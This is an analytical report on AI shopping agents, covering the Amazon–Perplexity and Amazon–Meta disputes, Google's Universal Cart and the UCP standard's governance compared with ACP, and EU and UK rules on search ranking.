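Amazon had its own shopping assistant before Google announced Universal Cart. By May it had merged its Rufus chatbot with Alexa+, its voice assistant, and put the combined assistant in its store's search bar. It was also trying to keep other companies' agents out of its store.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when its Comet browser was shopping for a customer, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling. On 9 March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*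 (2026) reports that the appeals court then suspended the order while it considered the case.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the order. The federal anti-hacking law applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges treated Comet's assistant as a tool and held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

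Rijo explained in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) that the court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The browser loads Amazon's pages on the user's computer, and Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions. The judges did not think that exchange amounted to entering Amazon's servers.

Circuit Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice." On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

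The ruling leaves Amazon several options. It concerned only a temporary order, so Amazon could still win at trial. In May, Chesney had scheduled the trial for 27 September 2027, according to Miller's *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* (2026). Rijo noted that Amazon can also still set rules for its site through its terms of service. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), so courts elsewhere in the country could disagree. A court might also decide differently about an agent that loads Amazon's pages on its maker's servers.

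Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that conflicts with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, as Constantin reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If the disputed statement is about which computers contact Amazon, the accusation concerns the central issue in the ruling.

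### The block on Muse and the talks with Meta

The ruling did not require Amazon to let agents use its store. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the app. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent had violated Amazon's conditions of use.

Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. It also said that agents bypass its store's personalization and show people products without considering their shopping history. Meta's description of its secure storage partly addresses the complaint about login details, but not the one about Muse failing to identify itself.

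Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout and which nobody needs a shop's permission to use. The appeals court did not choose between them. An agent is more like a browser if it only follows a customer's instructions, but it starts to look like a delivery app when its owner charges a fee and decides which shops' products to show.

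Amazon and Meta have since held several rounds of talks about giving Muse access to Amazon. On 25 November, Herrera reported that the main issues were search results and advertising, and that any deal would probably need the approval of both chief executives. Amazon was also worried about weakening its relationship with customers. It was unclear whether the companies would reach an agreement.

Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly 10% of its revenue. If agents bypassed the ads on 1% of Amazon's sales, and advertising fell in proportion, Amazon would lose about $690 million a year. At the 0.05% share that agents had at Stripe over the Black Friday weekend, it would lose about $34 million. Amazon is therefore mainly protecting itself against the possibility that agents might handle a much larger share of sales.

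Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, played down the threat from outside agents in October, saying that few customers buy with them because the experience is still poor. In November he said Amazon might admit them if they provided "a fair exchange of value," which presumably means money, advertising or data. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) notes that from the start the dispute raised the question of how money would change hands between the big platforms.

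UCP could carry Muse's orders to Amazon, but it would not resolve the talks by itself because it doesn't cover the two main issues, search rankings and ads.

### Microsoft and UCP's other backers

Microsoft is the hardest of these companies to assess. Sacra's *Stripe powers agentic checkout in ChatGPT*, an undated company profile of Stripe, reports that ACP is live in Microsoft Copilot. Forter lists six agents for the week of Black Friday, with shares that add up to 100%, and Copilot is not among them. Copilot probably had very few orders that week, unless Forter counts them under another name.

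The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) website lists Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that developed the standard. All three run rival shopping products, and none is known to use UCP for them. Their support still helps Google, because shops are more likely to build a UCP connection if Copilot or Muse might use it one day. But a company can help write a standard to keep its options open or to make sure the standard doesn't harm it, and being listed doesn't commit it to opening its store or sending its agent's orders through UCP.

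Stripe is also on the list, although it built ACP with OpenAI, which is not on the list. Stripe's software supports both protocols, so a shop that uses it may not have to choose between them.

### UCP and ACP compared

| | UCP | ACP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First release | January 2026 | September 2025 |
| Main developers | Google and Shopify, with retailers | OpenAI and Stripe, with merchants |
| Scope | Product search, carts, checkout, account linking and order updates | Single-item checkout at first; product feeds and promotions added in March 2026 |
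| Legal seller | The shop | The shop |
| Control over each order | The shop sets the price and decides when the order is ready | The shop sets the final price and accepts or declines the order |
| Control over which shops take part | Google selects shops for its own services | Shops applied to OpenAI to sell through Instant Checkout |
| Payment | The shop lists the methods it accepts, and a wallet such as Google Pay issues a token | ChatGPT passes on a token limited to one shop and one amount |
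| Purchases without final approval | Possible with the AP2 extension | Not in Instant Checkout, where the user confirmed each step |
| Known fee to the platform | None announced by Google | A small fee on Instant Checkout purchases |

The two protocols are most alike in how they process an order. In an ACP purchase, according to Search Engine Land, the merchant calculates the tax and final price, the user confirms, and ChatGPT passes a payment token to the merchant. The merchant then accepts or declines the order, and its payment processor charges the card. Google's native checkout follows nearly the same steps.

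UCP covers more of what happens before and after payment than ACP does. This matters for returns and orders of several items, but it gives developers more to build. When ACP launched, many shops could adopt it with less work, because those already using Stripe could turn on payments by agents with as little as one line of code.

Instant Checkout had an easier setup, and OpenAI had more than 700 million weekly users when it launched the feature, but too few shops and buyers used it. Google could face the same problem with native checkout. Its fallback is cart transfer, which resembles what OpenAI switched to in March.

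### Where Google is ahead and behind

Google's strongest advantage is probably its product data. The Shopping Graph lets it compare prices and stock across many shops without opening each page, while a browser-driving agent has to read the pages. Google's lead over ChatGPT may be smaller, since OpenAI receives product feeds from several large retailers and Shopify supplies its merchants' listings automatically. Google has 60 billion listings, but no comparable figure is known for OpenAI.

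The Gemini app has more than 1 billion monthly users, and ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. But OpenAI has nothing like Google Search, where people already look for products and can add them to the cart. Muse placed the most orders despite having far fewer users than Gemini or ChatGPT, so the number of shops where an agent can buy may matter more at this stage than its number of users.

Google has a clearer lead in payment. Many people already have a card and an address saved in their Google Account, and the cart can use them immediately. ChatGPT Wallet began with US subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan, so most ChatGPT users could not use it in its first holiday season. Amazon's customers have saved their cards too, but mainly for shopping on Amazon.

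Universal Cart launched a few weeks after Muse, and Tasks could not make purchases until ten days before Black Friday. This delay partly explains why Google accounted for so few of the orders that agents placed this season, though it should not matter much in the long run.

The cart's dependence on shops joining UCP is a more lasting weakness. If half of the shops a person used had joined, and the person bought from three of them at random, the cart could handle all three orders only about one time in eight. The participation of large retailers and Shopify improves those odds for common purchases, but not for a part that only a small specialist sells.

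Tasks could fill some of these gaps, because it can buy from shops that haven't joined UCP. But it also exposes Google to the same resistance Meta faces, and TechSpot reported that Amazon plans to block Google's agent too. If Meta pays Amazon for access or agrees to show Amazon's ads, other retailers with large advertising businesses will probably ask Google for similar terms.

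## Whether an open standard limits Google's power over shopping

Google calls UCP and AP2 open standards, and they are open in the sense that anyone can build on them. But Google and Shopify hold most of the power over UCP, and Google decides which shops can sell in its cart. There is little evidence so far that other companies' agents place many orders through UCP, so the standard has probably not weakened Google's position yet.

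### Building on the specifications

The public code for both protocols is under Apache 2.0, a common open-source license. Anyone can copy the code, change it and sell products based on it without paying Google or asking permission. For example, Amazon or a startup could build a shopping agent on UCP.

The license does not include UCP's web domain, ucp.dev. Control of the domain matters more than it would in most standards because agents accept a function only if its definition comes from the domain that matches its name. UCP reserves names that begin with "dev.ucp" for functions its governing body has approved. Google holds ucp.dev on that body's behalf, according to *Governance*, the Universal Commerce Protocol's rulebook.

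A group of shops that disliked UCP's direction could publish its own version of the checkout, but only under another name. Existing agents couldn't use it until their developers added support. A company that just wants to add a feature can publish an extension under its own domain, which can become part of the standard if enough shops and agents use it.

### Who decides how UCP changes

Two councils run UCP. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined one of them, the Tech Council, on 24 April (PPC Land, *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe join UCP Tech Council*, 2026). The table draws on the rulebook and on the list of seats in *UCP Tech Council expands*, an article from UCPChecker, a site that monitors shops' UCP profiles.

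| | Tech Council | Governing Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it decides | Changes to the specification | Changes that break older software, disputes over strategy, and who sits on the Tech Council |
| Google's votes | 4 | 1, plus a proxy vote for an open seat in the first year |
| Shopify's votes | 4 | 1 |
| Other companies' votes | 8, one each for Amazon, Etsy, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Stripe, Target and Wayfair | None in the first year |

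The rules originally gave Google and Shopify 8 of the 12 Tech Council votes. They now have 8 of 16, so they need one more vote to pass a change, but the other companies cannot outvote them.

The Governing Council is more powerful than the Tech Council, since it can veto the Tech Council's decisions and remove its members by a simple majority. In the first year, Google has two of the Governing Council's three votes, one of them by proxy. The rulebook justifies the proxy vote as a way to help UCP grow quickly. Shopify's main protection seems to be a rule that every member must be present for a decision, which would let it block a vote by staying away.

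The first year presumably ends in January 2027. After that, the Governing Council elects someone to the third seat each year. The rulebook does not say whether Google may use the proxy vote in that election. If so, Google could choose the new member alone. These rules date from about April, and Google and Shopify may have changed them since.

Newer members' influence also depends on who votes for the Tech Council's elected seats. The rulebook gives that vote to the whole council, but another copy of Universal Commerce Protocol's *Governance* gives it only to the founding members, which would leave Amazon and Meta without a vote. The Tech Council publishes minutes of its meetings, while the more powerful Governing Council publishes only quarterly summaries.

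Shopify has influence over the standard beyond its voting power. UCPChecker found that Shopify moved all its stores to the April release within four days, after which 99.4% of the stores the site had verified were using it. If Shopify declined to adopt a change, the change would reach few stores, even if Google supported it.

AP2 is more independent of Google now that the FIDO Alliance is responsible for it. Other companies have also given agent standards to neutral organizations. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in 2025, and Coinbase gave its x402 payment protocol to a foundation launched by the Linux Foundation in 2026. Google and Shopify have not announced a similar plan for UCP.

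### Getting into Google's cart

A shop can follow UCP fully and still have no Buy button on Google. According to Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account*, the shop needs a Merchant Center account in good standing and products that Google has approved for free listings. For native checkout, it must also give Google a return policy and a customer support contact.

Google excludes many products from native checkout, including subscriptions, engraved goods, pre-orders, used or refurbished items, and anything sold without a right of return. Some of these exclusions are practical, since a short payment form can't easily collect the wording of an engraving. But they are Google's rules, not UCP's, so a seller of refurbished phones could build a complete UCP connection and sell through another company's agent, but not through Google's checkout.

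Cart transfer is less restrictive. Once a shop lists the cart function in its UCP profile, its approved products are eligible for transfer from Google's cart unless the shop opts out. A shop that adds a cart for another agent may therefore make its products eligible for transfer from Google's cart too.

In August, Google still showed its Merchant Center tools for UCP only to pilot shops in the US, according to *Universal Commerce Protocol integration in Merchant Center*. A shop has to build its connection before it applies, so it can pay for the work and then be turned down, though the money is wasted only if no agent besides Google's uses the connection.

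UCP lets any agent contact a shop, but it doesn't give Google's rivals a place in Google Search or let them offer their own wallets in Google's checkout. Under AP2, a new agent's mandates, even if valid, are useless unless shops and payment companies trust the company behind the agent.

### How the standard could spread power or concentrate it

Supporters can argue that UCP weakens whichever agent company is largest, because a small agent can order from a connected shop just as Gemini can. The shop also keeps the sale and the customer, so if Google imposed bad terms, the shop could leave the cart and keep selling through other agents and its own site.

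This argument depends on shoppers following a shop that leaves Google's cart. If a shop makes $10 on each kettle and Google introduces a fee of $3 per order, the shop would earn $7 on each sale in the cart. It would earn more by leaving only if over 70% of those customers still bought its kettle another way. UCP makes it easier for another agent to take the order, but shoppers would still have to choose to use that agent.

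Critics can argue that UCP does not limit Google's main sources of power. Google runs the search page where many people start shopping, ranks the products they see, and supplies the wallet they pay with. UCP has no rules for ranking and does not require a platform to accept rival wallets. But it makes joining Google's cart cheaper for shops, and each new shop makes the cart more useful to shoppers, which gives other shops a reason to join.

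The web shows that an open standard can coexist with a dominant company. Anyone can publish a web page without Google's permission, yet Google has had more than 90% of the search market in Europe for decades, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google became powerful by ranking pages, which web standards never covered.

The critics' argument holds only if shoppers keep starting at Google, and Muse's large lead over Google in orders placed by agents this autumn gives some reason to doubt that they will. But Muse bought through shops' ordinary websites rather than through UCP. Competition may well limit Google's power over shopping, but UCP has so far contributed little to that competition.

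### The European Commission's decision

The European Union has tried to limit how Google uses its search page. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers," large platforms that businesses rely on to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from favoring their own services in rankings over similar services from other companies.

On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Of this, €460 million was for favoring its own services, including shopping, hotels, transport and sports, in search results. The other €430 million was for restricting how app developers on Google Play direct users to cheaper offers elsewhere.

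The search complaint is old. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its comparison shopping service, and the EU's highest court rejected Google's appeal (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine*). The new search fine is only about 0.13% of Alphabet's yearly turnover. The order to stop within 60 days puts more pressure on Google than the fine does, because ignoring it could bring repeated penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

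Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, set out the Commission's test. Google breaks the rule if all three of these are true:

1. Google shows a service of its own in or beside the search results that is distinct from ordinary search.
2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results.
3. Google treats its own service more favorably.

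A unit on the results page counts as distinct if people can use it to filter and compare competing offers they might buy, or if Google fills it from a pre-selected pool instead of searching all websites.

Universal Cart would probably count as distinct on both grounds, because shoppers can compare and buy products there, and its listings come largely from data that shops supply. To find the cart illegal in the EU, the Commission would also have to identify similar services in the results, such as price comparison sites, and show that Google treated them worse.

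The decision makes no finding about AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and in July the Commission said it would keep discussing the proposals. The Initiative for Neutral Search, a campaign group, warned that Google could restrict competition again if the ban did not cover the two features. These talks could affect the cart more than the fine does, because Google wants people to shop in AI Mode.

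### Google's response and the missing EU date

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the outcome "product degradation driven by a small group of self-serving complainants" (*Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*). In July Google said it was considering an appeal.

On 8 September Google changed its search results in Europe. One specialized search service, such as a hotel comparison site, now appears at the top, followed by two others with fewer details. Below them is a row of hotels, airlines or restaurants without real-time prices. Foo reported in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* that Google considered this the largest drop in quality in its 29-year search history. Google also said that earlier changes under the act had cut free, direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%.

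Google may be right that the results are worse, but outsiders can't check. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that all the figures come from Google. The 30% figure is also ambiguous. Travelers may have given up, or may have booked the same rooms through comparison sites that Google used to show less prominently.

Google has not explained why the cart has no EU launch date. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US, with checkout built into Search* (Constantin, 2026) says Europe's absence "is not an oversight" and points to the fine, but that link is the reporter's inference.

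The plans Google published in May already left out the EU, two months before the fine. The investigation may have been the reason, because the Commission had told Google in March 2025 that it seemed to be breaking the rule. Google may also have had more ordinary reasons, such as having to support many languages and national tax rules. It has not publicly dropped its planned UK launch of UCP checkout, although the UK now has its own ranking rule.

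### Rules on ranking and on rival assistants

The UK rule requires Google to apply the same objective criteria to its own products and other companies' equivalent products, according to TechHelp's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search*. Google can test new search and AI features outside the rule, generally for up to six months. It must also give at least 30 business days' notice of important ranking changes that businesses can act on. A shop could use that time to correct its product data before losing sales.

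In October 2025, the UK's competition regulator included AI Mode among the Google services it could subject to special rules, but left out the Gemini assistant. Unless this has since changed, a cart in Google Search would face stricter rules in the UK than the same cart in the Gemini app.

US measures concern how Google distributes its products, not how it ranks shops. Court-ordered remedies in the search monopoly case restrict Google's bundling of Gemini with its other products for six years, according to Electe's *Google Can't Bundle Gemini Anymore. Now What?*. Qualified competitors can also get parts of Google's search index and data on how people use it. These remedies may help other companies' assistants get onto phones, but Google can still put its own cart in Search and choose which shops to admit.

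The EU issued two similar orders on 16 July, a week before the fine. One covers rival AI services' access to Android phones, and the other covers other companies' access to search data (Law Society of Ireland, *Google must act on EU DMA guidance*, 2026). AI chatbots that offer search can qualify for the data. Google must start sharing it in January 2027, and Android users should see changes from July 2027, according to the European Commission (2026). Google has appealed the data-sharing order, warning of "irreversible harm" (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

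These orders address the weak point in the supporters' argument, its assumption that shoppers are willing and able to start somewhere other than Google. If ChatGPT or Muse were as easy to open on an Android phone as Gemini, more people might shop with them. Those assistants could then use UCP to buy from shops that had built their connections with Google in mind.

### What would settle the question

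The most useful figure would be the share of UCP orders placed by agents other than Google's. Forter's data suggest that this share is very low. In the week of Black Friday, ChatGPT and Google together placed 20% of agents' orders at shops in Forter's network, and 20% of agents' orders there went through a protocol. If ChatGPT used only OpenAI's own protocol, Google placed practically all the UCP orders. Forter has not published the number of UCP orders each agent placed, and the share may differ in other networks.

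Shopify could publish the share of its merchants' UCP orders that Google and rival agents each place. Shops would have a real alternative to Google's cart if rival agents placed half of all UCP orders by the end of 2027, but if Google still placed 90%, UCP would mainly be a way for shops to sell through Google.

If Google began charging shops for orders placed in its cart, some might leave. Their sales afterward would be a harder test of whether the open standard limits Google's power, because they would show whether customers followed the shops elsewhere.

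Researchers could already test Google's statement that offering its checkout does not affect ranking. They could record the positions of several hundred shops' products before and after the shops turned on the checkout. They would need to compare these shops with others that improved their product data without adding the checkout, because better data alone can raise a product's position.

Google could lose a vote on UCP's Governing Council for the first time as early as January, when its proxy vote should end. An independent third member could then side with Shopify against Google.
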